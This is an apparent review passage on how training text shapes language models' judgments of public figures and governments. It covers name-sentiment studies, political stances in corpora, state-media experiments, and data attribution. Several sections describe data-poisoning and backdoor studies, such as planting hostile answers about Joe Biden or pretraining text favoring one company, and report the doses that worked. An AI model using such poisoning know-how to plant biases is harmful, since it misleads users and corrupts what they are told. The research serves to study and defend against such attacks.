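Early evidence that coverage of public figures affects what models write came from a study of first names. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) had eight models complete phrases such as "Donald is a" 50 times for each name. The names included many common American ones and the first names of people often in the news. A sentiment analyzer then scored how negative the endings were, from 0 to 1. Politicians' names stood out most in GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages.

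| Version of GPT-2 | Donald | Bernie | Hillary | Average name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Medium | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Large | 0.44 or less | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| XL | 0.55 | 0.48 or less | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Most names scored within about 0.08 of the average, so these differences are large. They are also somewhat erratic. The most negative name in the XL version was Alice, at 0.62, which can't be explained by an association with a politician.

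When given a first name, the models often wrote about a famous person with that name. After "Donald" alone, GPT-2 XL gave "Trump" a 71% probability of coming next. Even after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was 34%. The rate of such completions varied with the type of training text. Given the first names of people in the news, GPT-2 XL completed 45% of them with the newsmaker's surname, while an earlier GPT trained on fiction did so for 5%. Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia, supplied the surnames of historical figures more often than those of newsmakers (42% against 15%). These models also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training text.

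The sentiment scores measured the tone of each ending as a whole, not its sentiment toward the person. The most negative ending that the small version wrote for "Bernie" begins by describing a progressive who would advocate a $15 minimum wage, but nearly all the rest is about Trump's remarks on immigrants and Muslims. The most negative one for "Hillary" calls her a reckless candidate and accuses her of corruption. A high score could therefore mean that the web pages criticized a politician or only that political news is grim. "Donald" and "Bernie" scored about equally badly, although the two men are political opponents, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

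Shwartz and colleagues also found that further training on other text reduced a related effect. They gave question-answering models 26 templates about two people and checked whether swapping the names changed the answer. Without extra training, one model, RoBERTa-large, changed its answer 9.8% of the time on one type of question and 2.5% on another. After extra training on reading-comprehension exercises, the rates fell to 7.7% and 0.2%. But on the five templates most sensitive to names, the rate for the first type rose from 31.2% to 33.8%. The researchers did not repeat the "Donald is a" test after such training, so they did not show that it makes the negative endings milder.

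A better way to isolate the effect of the corpus is to train the same model on different corpora. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained four sizes of BERT, a model that learns by filling in blanks, on English pages from Common Crawl, on Wikipedia and on a mixture of the two, for 12 models in all. Each model completed sentences about some 50 groups of people, such as Muslims, the elderly and the deaf. The researchers used a sentiment classifier to score the 20 most likely words for each blank, as well as the sentences in both corpora that mention the groups.

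For nearly every group, the Common Crawl sentences were more negative than the Wikipedia ones. Models trained on Common Crawl likewise gave the most negative completions, those trained on Wikipedia gave the least negative, and those trained on the mixture fell in between. Larger models generally gave more negative completions. Ali and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models are better at picking up what the data contains.

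The models had the same design and training steps, so the choice of corpus must have caused the difference between them. But Common Crawl and Wikipedia differ in many ways besides sentiment, including topic and style, and the completions reflect this. Models trained on Common Crawl often produced insults such as "stupid" and "insane", whereas typical negative words from the Wikipedia models were "injured" and "wounded". The classifier counts both kinds as negative, though only the insults express a low opinion of anyone.

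Ali and colleagues also did not report whether the groups with the worst coverage in a corpus got the worst completions from the models trained on it, which is the comparison closest to the question about people. Their models were very small by current standards, with at most 110 million parameters, and were trained for only 8,000 steps. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), which compares models' completions with passages from Wikipedia, also found that sentiment toward ethnic groups and genders varied with the pretraining data. Models trained on the paper's healthcare corpus wrote more neutrally about ethnic groups.

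### Political stances in data and models

The largest comparisons of training data with models' opinions concern politics. *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, 2025) originally studied the data used to train Olmo 2. A later revision covers the two main sets of text used to train the Olmo 3 base model, along with the example answers and preference ratings from its post-training. It also covers RefinedWeb and the Pile, older corpora used to train Falcon 2 and Pythia.

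For the original version, the researchers drew about 300,000 documents from Olmo 2's first pretraining stage and 200,000 from its second, excluding computer code. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document in a corpus the same chance of selection and needs only one pass through it.

In the revision, two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labeled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They were instructed to consider partisan vocabulary, such as "estate tax" or "death tax", as well as the policies a document supports and what it leaves out. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document was labeled with that side. If they chose opposite sides, it received Gemma's label.

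About 5.4% of pretraining documents and 2.5% of post-training documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset: by 1.66 to 2.55 to one in the pretraining corpora, 6.29 to one in the example answers, and 4.47 to one in the preference data.

The classifiers had the same kind of problem as the one that misjudged Senator Ortega. On news articles labeled by people, Qwen3.5 alone found 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma 4 found 68% and 50%. Ceron and colleagues note that the real share of left-leaning documents may therefore be higher than they report. Errors on neutral documents could move the ratio either way. Qwen3.5 assigned a side to about 10% of the neutral news articles. Such errors should be rarer in a pretraining corpus, where most neutral documents are about subjects such as programming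 or cancer research, but neutral documents make up about 95% of the pretraining sample. If the classifiers mistook 1% of them for left-leaning, those errors would make up more than a sixth of the documents counted as political.

As a second check, the researchers used the political leanings of 94 American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from this group, depending on the corpus. But 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so they would have supplied 79% even if every outlet had contributed the same number of documents. The check therefore adds little evidence of a tilt.

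The researchers also labeled whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, and asked the models about the same policies using statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. These are the results for RefinedWeb, counting only documents that took a position:

| Policy | Side that favors it | Documents in support |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Left | 79% |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | Left | 76% |
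| Expanded welfare state | Left | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 61% |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 46% |
| Law and order | Right | 43% |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | Right | 29% |
| Liberal economic policy (such as deregulation) | Right | 26% |

The models' stances toward people tended to match those in their training data. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset it learned from, the correlation between the two averaged 0.88. It ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after training on example answers.

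Eight policies are a small basis for a correlation. The usual margin of error comes from converting the correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

and adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of policies. For r = 0.88 and n = 8, this gives a range from 0.46 to 0.98 after converting back. These are also the limits that Ceron and colleagues report for Falcon 2. The range for Pythia runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so its result is compatible with no relationship at all.

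The eight policies also divide along political lines in RefinedWeb, with majority support for all four that the left favors and for none of the four that the right favors. If the model's stances in the table were shuffled at random within each group of four, their correlation with the data would still average about 0.83. Most of the 0.88 could therefore come from a general leaning to the left in both the data and the model, without any closer match on particular policies.

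The correlations also do not show that each model reflects its own corpus. The stances in the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and those in RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997, so a model trained on one corpus would probably match the others about as well. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as "associative rather than causal".

The post-training data contains less political text, but that text is more one-sided. The example answers showed significantly stronger stances than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, and the preference data did so on three. The correlation between data and model was 0.91 for the base model with its second-stage data and 0.96 after training on example answers, but this difference is well within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that pretraining had already produced the match, though they caution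 that base models answer such questions inconsistently.

The ratio for example answers was about 12 to 1 in the original version, which studied Olmo 2 and used a different classifier. It isn't clear how much of the drop to 6.3 comes from the new data and how much from the new classifier.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2025) compared language models' answers with the public's on 32 US Supreme Court cases, which covered subjects such as abortion, guns and voting. An existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. The researchers put the same questions to eight models 30 times each. They also searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords from each case and used Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's.

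Two versions of the original Olmo correlated with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, at 0.63 and 0.57. With 32 cases, the margin of error for 0.63 runs from 0.36 to 0.80, which is wide but clearly above zero. The models generally showed no significant correlation with surveyed opinion. To compare two correlations involving the same model, Xu and colleagues used the Williams test, which accounts for any agreement between the corpus and the public. By this test, both versions of Olmo matched Dolma significantly better than the public, Democrats or Republicans. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the closest public approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats, but the difference was not significant.

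GPT-4o also matched Dolma and two other corpora better than it matched the surveyed groups, although OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on. A close match with a corpus therefore doesn't show that the model learned its opinions from that corpus. The method may also favor the corpora, because a language model rated the documents. If its ratings partly reflected its own opinions, the corpora would seem closer to the opinions of language models in general, while the survey results would be unaffected.

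Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with Olmo's post-training data, but that data contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one set and 10 in the other, which is too few to contradict Ceron and colleagues.

### From issues to people

A model that shares its corpus's opinion of a carbon tax may still not share its opinion of a senator. Writers often dislike politicians whose policies they support, and they write most about the people who anger them. Suppose a corpus has 200 left-leaning documents and 100 right-leaning ones. Each left-leaning document mentions a Democratic senator once, with mild approval (+0.1), and each right-leaning one attacks her five times (−0.6). Her average target sentiment is

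(200 × 0.1 − 500 × 0.6) / 700 = −0.40

so she has hostile coverage in a corpus where her own side wrote twice as many documents.

The documents in these studies are often about people, but the labels don't measure how favorably the documents describe them. One document that Xu and colleagues retrieved for a case on handgun bans is about gun owners' fears of Barack Obama and what happened to gun sales while he was president, but its rating measures only support for letting governments ban handguns. Ceron and colleagues found a cluster of documents about Trump, Obama and the Clinton campaign among the main topics of both left-leaning and right-leaning text in all six datasets. They did not measure how either side described the politicians. For physicists and film stars, a left–right label often gives no information about how favorably a text describes them.

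No known study has measured sentiment toward many named people in a model's training corpus and compared it with that model's evaluations of them. Researchers have done each part separately. *Combining Objective and Subjective Perspectives for Political News Understanding* (2024) reports mention counts and average sentiment for politicians in a large collection of French political news, but does not compare them with the evaluations of a model trained on it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) analyzes what 20 conversational models and six base models write, including about named politicians and journalists, but does not analyze their training data. A study combining the two could measure exposure using the mention counts and code that Mozafari and colleagues published for Olmo 3's corpus.

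The missing study is feasible with Olmo 3. Researchers could choose 1,000 public figures from different professions, including some notorious people, whose names appear in the corpus anywhere from a few hundred to several million times. They would draw up to 400 passages about each person and replace the names with a placeholder before labeling the passages. The labels would record the writer's own attitude separately from quoted opinions. Human labelers would check enough passages for each type of person to detect whether errors were more common for some types than others. Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to label every 100,000 documents, so 400,000 passages would take about four days.

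The researchers would then ask the base model and the assistant to choose the more trustworthy or more able of two people. Comparing each person with 50 others requires 25,000 pairs, or 50,000 questions if each pair appears in both orders. Separate questions about fame would show whether the models were confusing fame with merit. The results could go into an equation such as

J = c + β₁v + β₂L + β₃(v × L)

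where J is the person's score, v is average target sentiment, L is the logarithm of exposure, and c and the βs are numbers that the researchers estimate from the data. The toy model predicts that β₃ is positive, because sentiment should matter more for people with more mentions. If the default is close to neutral, it also predicts that β₂ is near zero. The rival hypothesis predicts a positive β₂.

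Such a study could still mistake the effect of conduct for the effect of coverage. Comparing two models trained on different corpora, A and B, would reduce this problem. In a simplified version, each model's score for a person is the sum of an effect of that person's conduct and an effect of the coverage in the model's corpus. The person's conduct is the same in both cases, so subtracting one score from the other removes it:

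J_A − J_B = β(v_A − v_B)

If β is positive, people rank higher in the model whose corpus describes them more favorably. The comparison works only if the two corpora describe the same people differently, and general collections of English web pages may be too alike. Researchers could get larger differences by training the same small model separately on text from admiring and hostile websites, much as Ali and colleagues trained BERT on Common Crawl and on Wikipedia.

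## Experiments that add text and measure the change in judgment

Researchers can test how coverage of a senator affects a model's judgment by training copies of one model on different added text and asking all the copies the same questions. A difference between the copies' answers can't come from the senator's conduct, whereas a correlation between a corpus and a model's opinions could. The researchers also know exactly which text each copy received.

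Any further training changes a model somewhat, whatever the text is about. A fair test therefore compares a copy trained on text about a senator with both the original model and a copy trained on the same amount of text about something else.

Ideally, researchers would pretrain a large model from scratch on each mixture of text, but this is usually far too expensive. Most instead use continued pretraining, which gives an existing model more next-word training on chosen documents. This differs from ordinary pretraining in several ways. The added text comes last, and late text tends to influence a model more than early text. The added text is also concentrated on the chosen documents, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes articles about a minister with unrelated text such as recipes and computer code. On the other hand, the added text has to overcome associations that the model has already formed.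 Continued pretraining can therefore show that a text can shift a judgment, and in which direction, but the effect might be much larger or smaller in ordinary pretraining.

### State-coordinated news on the Chinese web

The most thorough experiment of this kind is about a government and its leaders. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) reports six linked studies of whether a government's control of the news influences what models write about that government.

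Waight and colleagues started with two collections of Chinese articles, both of which they call "state-coordinated" media. One has about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

They then searched CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, for the same wording, and counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Pages about soccer and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

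Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so the wording had spread well beyond its official sources. Most of the pages shared some passages with an article rather than reprinting it, and many combined several unrelated items. When two research assistants checked pairs just above the cutoff, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other 95%.

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can search those companies' corpora this way, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the text in the models' output. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and counted how often a model produced nearly the same ending. The rates ran from 3% to almost 10%, at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The openings of the official phrases had more varied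 continuations on the web than those of the ordinary phrases, which suggests that the rates weren't high simply because official phrases are easier to guess.

The models' training data therefore very probably included this text. But a model can memorize a slogan without its judgments coming to match the opinion the slogan expresses, so memorization alone is weak evidence that the text affected those judgments.

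### Training a model on scripted news

To test the effect on judgment, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and little Chinese in its training data. They gave copies of it one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
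- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without those that resembled state-coordinated media

To reduce computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They then fine-tuned every copy of the model on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English, so that it could answer questions.

Each copy answered 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the more favorable one. The original model had received the same fine-tuning but none of the added Chinese text. GPT-4o chose the answers of the copy trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news almost 80% of the time, and 50% would mean no overall change. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so this copy was trained on no more than 3.3 million tokens of scripted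 news.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, and scripted news had the strongest effect. If the researchers had tested scripted news alone, they would have attributed to the scripts some of the effect of training on more Chinese text. The gap between scripted and other state-controlled news is harder to interpret, because scripted articles may praise the government more or may repeat the same wording more consistently. The two sets also covered somewhat different events, since the researchers matched them only by broad topic.

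A win rate measures how often an answer is more favorable but not how much more favorable it is, so slight changes in wording could produce the same win rate as reversals of opinion. Some changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news called China a democratic country. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated each answer individually, and scripted news again increased favorability toward China more than the other two kinds of text did.

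The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. In both models, the effect carried over to questions in other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers about other countries changed much less. The effect of the scripted news shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese. Fine-tuning in English may therefore have preserved more of the new Chinese associations than a commercial developer's multilingual post-training would.

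Only 45 of the 144 questions were about leaders, with nine each about Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. These called for evaluative judgments, such as whether Deng had done more good than harm. The other 99 were about institutions, such as courts and elections, or the country as a whole. The win rate of almost 80% covers all 144 questions. A copy could have reached it by winning all 99 of the other questions and only 16 of the 45 about leaders, though such a lopsided result is unlikely.

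GPT-4o also chose the answer more favorable to the country, even when the question was about a person. An answer that condemned Mao but praised later leaders for repairing the damage could count as favorable to China. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that added text can change how a model describes a government, but weaker evidence about its judgments of individual leaders.

### Commercial models in two languages

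A model tends to draw more on text in the language of the question, so if state-coordinated media has influenced commercial models, they should describe China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated each pair of answers into a single language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favorable answer without knowing which language each had come from. For 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance. The assistants judged favorability toward the subject of each question, and some subjects were leaders, so this test is more relevant to judgments of people than the Llama experiment. But only 21 of the 70 questions about China were about Mao,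 Deng or Xi, and the 75.3% covers all 70.

The researchers also ran a larger test with language models as judges. These are the results for China:

| Model | Chinese answer judged more favorable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom. Most models' FavScores were higher in Mandarin for democratic leaders too, which suggested that models might be more favorable to everyone in that language. The lack of a clear pattern for the two democracies is some evidence against that. The comparison with English still can't separate the state's influence from that of ordinary Chinese writers, who may also describe their country more favorably than foreigners do.

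To check whether the pattern also appears in real use, the researchers collected 822 prompts from WildChat, a public set of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and the researchers used GPT-4o to rate how favorable the models' answers were to whichever one the prompt mentioned. All the commercial models tested were more favorable in Chinese. The result combines Xi with the party, so it doesn't measure favorability toward Xi alone.

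The last of the six studies covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Four GPT and Claude models answered questions about each country in that language and in English. For countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable than answers in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favorable, or the English ones were more favorable.

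Here the researchers did separate the types of question. The pattern held for questions about countries and institutions, but on questions about leaders the differences were much smaller and the Claude models stayed near 50%. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. The choice of leaders may also have contributed, because most countries' lists had two politicians in power and two in opposition. A controlled press would praise those in power and attack the opposition, so averaging over all four could hide both effects.

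Waight and colleagues base their argument on their six studies taken together. The 37-country comparison is correlational, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they captured almost none of the indirect effects of state control, and that none of their experiments shows how a commercial model would answer if it had never been trained on state-controlled media.

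The *Nature* paper has drawn little published criticism. flyingpenguin's *State media control influences LLMs*, a blog post, objects that the paper's description of state propaganda also fits American institutions, which it says have filled English text with a false story about George Washington. The paper argues that any powerful institution could have such an influence, so the objection extends that argument more than it refutes it. Still, the objection is a reminder that English is not a neutral baseline. The researchers repeated the 37-country comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English, and the pattern held except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

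Waight and colleagues also report replicating the memorization test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country comparison with the newest models available at publication. But the experiment that altered a model's training text used only Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which are now old.

### Hostile examples about Joe Biden

Experiments on individual people come mostly from security research on the risk that someone might tamper with training data. In an early example, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) altered fine-tuning data so that the name of a fictional person, "James Bond", would make a model more likely to label a text as positive. The experiment deliberately created the kind of association that the name-swapping study found models already have with some politicians' names.

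The clearest results about a real politician come from Yan, Yadav and colleagues' *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023). They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 52,000 examples to follow instructions. They replaced some of these examples with questions about Joe Biden paired with hostile answers, retrained the model, and asked it 200 new questions about him. They then used ChatGPT to label each answer's sentiment toward Biden.

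| Examples about Biden added | Share of training examples | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 520 with ordinary answers | 1% | 0.5% |
| 26 with hostile answers | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 with hostile answers | 0.1% | 40% |
| 520 with hostile answers | 1% | 44.5% |

Using 520 hostile examples instead of 52 added less than 5 points. Yan and colleagues think the effect levels off because many of the questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave no room for criticism.

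The increase in hostility was largely limited to Biden. After training on the 520 hostile examples, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. The share changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points for the other people tested, including Elon Musk, Tim Cook and Isaac Newton.

The same number of hostile examples raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 72% for OpenAI but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that pretraining had included much less about OpenAI, which was then fairly new, so the model's judgment of it was easier to change. The toy model predicts the same for people with few mentions. But the comparison covers only three subjects, which differ in many ways besides how often people had written about them.

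In additional tests with LoRA, larger models were somewhat more susceptible to hostile training. Afterward, 33.0% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers about Biden were negative, compared with 40.5% for a 65-billion-parameter model. Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had already been through commercial post-training, and 29% of its answers about Biden became negative.

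The small number of examples is the most surprising part. The researchers asked for answers of under 100 words, so 26 answers total less than about 2,600 words. Suppose a base model has read 100,000 mentions of a politician with an average sentiment of +0.2. Adding 26 mentions at −1 lowers the average by only 0.0003. The toy model, which counts every mention equally, therefore can't explain the result.

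A likely reason is that fine-tuning selects among the kinds of writer a base model has already learned to imitate, and a few dozen hostile answers may be enough to make it usually write as a critic. If so, the experiment mostly brought out an opinion the model had learned in pretraining, and 26 hostile newspaper articles in a pretraining corpus would have far less effect.

The way researchers score answers also affects how strong such effects appear. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) trained models on politically biased commentary, then tested them on 50 new questions about Biden. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from −1 (in his favor) to +1 (against him) based on how favorable, specific and persuasive they were. Unlike a count of negative answers, this score distinguishes mild criticism from a sustained attack. But a larger model may get a more extreme score because it argues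 better, even if its judgment of Biden is no more negative.

### Preferences planted during pretraining

Planting text during pretraining more closely matches how ordinary coverage reaches a model, and it lets researchers check whether the effect survives post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) added text to the pretraining data that favored one product in a pair over the other, or that gave false answers to factual questions. After post-training, the models still leaned consistently toward the favored products and false answers.

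Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much of such an effect remains after fine-tuning. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, to which they added text favoring one company in a pair of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus or Pfizer and Moderna. The added text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations and safety examples that contained none of the added text.

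To measure the preference, they took 20 new statements favoring one company and checked whether the model gave them a higher probability than the same statements with the names swapped. This is close to a pairwise comparison, but it compares the probabilities of statements instead of asking the model for an opinion.

The planted text clearly shifted the preferences of both base and fine-tuned models. In the base models, the shift was about the same at every size, particularly at the higher doses. But fine-tuning removed more of it in larger models. About 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and less than 15% in the two largest (709 million and 1.3 billion). For example, if planted text had raised a base model's preference for Boeing from 50% to 90%, keeping 40% of the shift would leave the preference at 66%, and keeping 15% would leave it at 56%.

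Commercial models are much larger than these and go through far more post-training, so they might retain even less. Graf and colleagues didn't test models of that size, and the trend may not continue. Yan and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible to hostile text, but their text was in the fine-tuning data, so no later stage of training could weaken its effect.

### How much text is needed

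How much added text it takes to change a model's answers depends on the stage of training and on what counts as a change. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studied continued pretraining on false factual claims and found that, when all the added text was false, the models' answers visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens.

| Experiment | Stage | Text added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues: China | Continued pretraining | Up to 3.3 million tokens, all of them scripted news | More favorable than the original almost 80% of the time |
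| *Layer of Truth*: facts | Continued pretraining | About 100,000 tokens, all of them false claims | A visible shift toward the false answers |
| Graf and colleagues: companies | Pretraining from scratch | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | A clear shift, much of which fine-tuning removed |
| Yan and colleagues: Joe Biden | Fine-tuning | 26 examples, or 0.05% of the total | Negative answers up from 0% to 26% |

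These doses look different as percentages than as absolute amounts. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a dose of 0.001% was about 26,000 tokens for their smallest model and 520,000 for their largest. In the experiment on China, the added text was 100% scripted news, but it was tiny compared with the text Llama 2 had already been trained on.

Repetition also complicates the comparison. Graf and colleagues drew the planted text for each experiment from only 40 short passages. If a passage is about 50 tokens long, each one appeared about 260 times in the largest model's training data at the lowest dose. This resembles a slogan spreading across the web more than 10,000 journalists each writing their own article about a senator. Scripted news is also repetitive, but it covers many more events.

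The effect does not always grow steadily with the amount of added text. In *Layer of Truth*, the models' answers often stayed the same for a long time and then switched abruptly to the false claim. The same amount of text also changed answers about some facts more than others. The toy model predicts a gradual change in probability, which can still produce a sudden switch when a model has to choose between two answers. A politician's rank in pairwise comparisons might therefore stay the same through months of bad coverage and then drop.

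These experiments show that changing a small share of a training set can be enough to change a model's judgments, especially in fine-tuning data, and that post-training can undo much of the effect of pretraining. None of them shows how many articles it would take to change a commercial model's judgment of a senator.

### Separating frequency from sentiment

Most of these experiments changed both how often the training text mentioned the target and how favorably it did so. For example, adding 26 hostile examples about Biden also added 26 mentions of him. The experiment on China compared equal numbers of scripted and other state-controlled articles on similar topics, so the amount of coverage stayed roughly constant while the content changed. But the researchers did not match the two sets by how often they named each leader.

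In a follow-up test, Yan and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of frequency from that of sentiment. They kept the hostile examples at 0.5% of the training data (about 260 examples) and added increasing numbers of examples with ordinary answers about Biden. The last column of the table shows how often answers would be negative if the rate simply followed the hostile share of the Biden examples.

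| Hostile examples | Ordinary examples | Hostile share | Negative answers | Negative answers if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 0 | 100% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 260 | 130 | 67% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 260 | 260 | 50% | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| 260 | 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 260 | 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 14.8% |

The close match suggests that the model responded to the ratio of hostile to ordinary examples. If only the number of hostile examples mattered, the rate would have stayed at 44.5%. This is good evidence for the averaging in the toy model, at least within fine-tuning data.

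The experiment by Yan and colleagues doesn't show that mentioning Biden more often in itself improves a model's judgment of him, because the ordinary examples were probably not neutral. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote them, and 86.5% of its answers to the 200 test questions about Biden were positive. Adding its answers to the training data therefore increased the number of mentions and probably also raised their average sentiment.

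The test with 520 ordinary examples and no hostile ones is more informative about the effect of frequency. Alpaca was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of its answers, so the added examples probably matched its existing judgment. After training on them, it was positive in 78.0%. In the same test, the share of positive answers rose from 82.0% to 86.5% for OpenAI and fell from 35.5% to 34.5% for abortion. With 200 questions per subject, these changes could all be due to chance. The toy model predicts no change when coverage matches the existing judgment, whereas the rival hypothesis predicts a rise. But Biden had been vice president for eight years, so 520 more mentions may be too few to produce a detectable rise.

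Invented people would make a better test, because they have no earlier coverage and no conduct to judge. Researchers could pretrain small models on text that mentions some of these people 100 times and others 10,000 times, with separate groups for hostile, neutral and friendly coverage. The neutral group would be the most informative, because the toy model predicts opposite trends for it with and without a frequency bonus. With the earlier default of +0.1 and its weight of 100, judgments would fall from +0.05 at 100 mentions to 0.00 at 10,000 if there were no bonus. With a bonus of 0.05 for each tenfold increase in mentions, they would rise from +0.15 to +0.20.

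## Tracing a judgment back to particular training documents

When researchers plant text about someone, they know what they added and look for its effect. Data attribution methods instead start from a finished model's judgment and try to find the training documents responsible for it. For example, if a model judges Hale, one of the two invented senators in the classifier example, to be dishonest, Hale's staff might want to know which of several billion documents led to that judgment. Some methods involve retraining the model, while others only search for shared phrases, and they can give very different answers.

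### The retraining test

The most direct test is to train the model again without a document and see whether the judgment changes. For this, the judgment has to be a number. One option is to give a base model the opening "As a senator, Hale has been" and compare the probabilities of a favorable and an unfavorable ending:

J = log P("honest") − log P("dishonest")

If the probabilities are 3% and 1%, J is log 3, or about 1.10. This may not reflect a favorable judgment of Hale, because "honest" may be the more likely word after any senator's name. If the average for similar senators is log 5, or about 1.61, Hale's J is 0.51 below average. A careful study would average this difference over many openings and pairs of words, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

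The effect of a document, or of a group of documents S, is then

effect of S = J(trained on everything) − J(trained without S)

If J falls from 1.10 to 0.92 without a certain profile of Hale, the profile had raised the judgment by 0.18.

One retrained copy isn't enough to measure a document's effect, because training is partly random. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found that results differed even when they repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same documents in the same order. They attribute this to the way training spreads calculations over many processors. Researchers therefore have to do several training runs with the document and several without it, then compare the average results of the two groups.

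Doing this for every document isn't feasible, since a large model may learn from three billion of them. Nadkarni and colleagues used a version that takes less computation. The developers of OLMo 2 published its training data and copies of the model saved during training. The researchers started from one of these copies, altered the documents that came next, and repeated only that stretch of training.

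In one experiment, researchers looked at facts that the model had learned during a particular stretch of training, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both Paris and France with an unrelated one. Accuracy on such facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either place kept the model from learning these facts at all. This required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, but accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

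If judgments of people form in a similar way, removing the pages that put Hale's name near "dishonest" would leave some of the judgment in place. In another experiment, they tested an association instead of a fact by swapping "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. The model then relied less on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun referred to.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

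Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate a training document's effect using only the finished model. They calculate how the model would change if the document were given slightly more weight.

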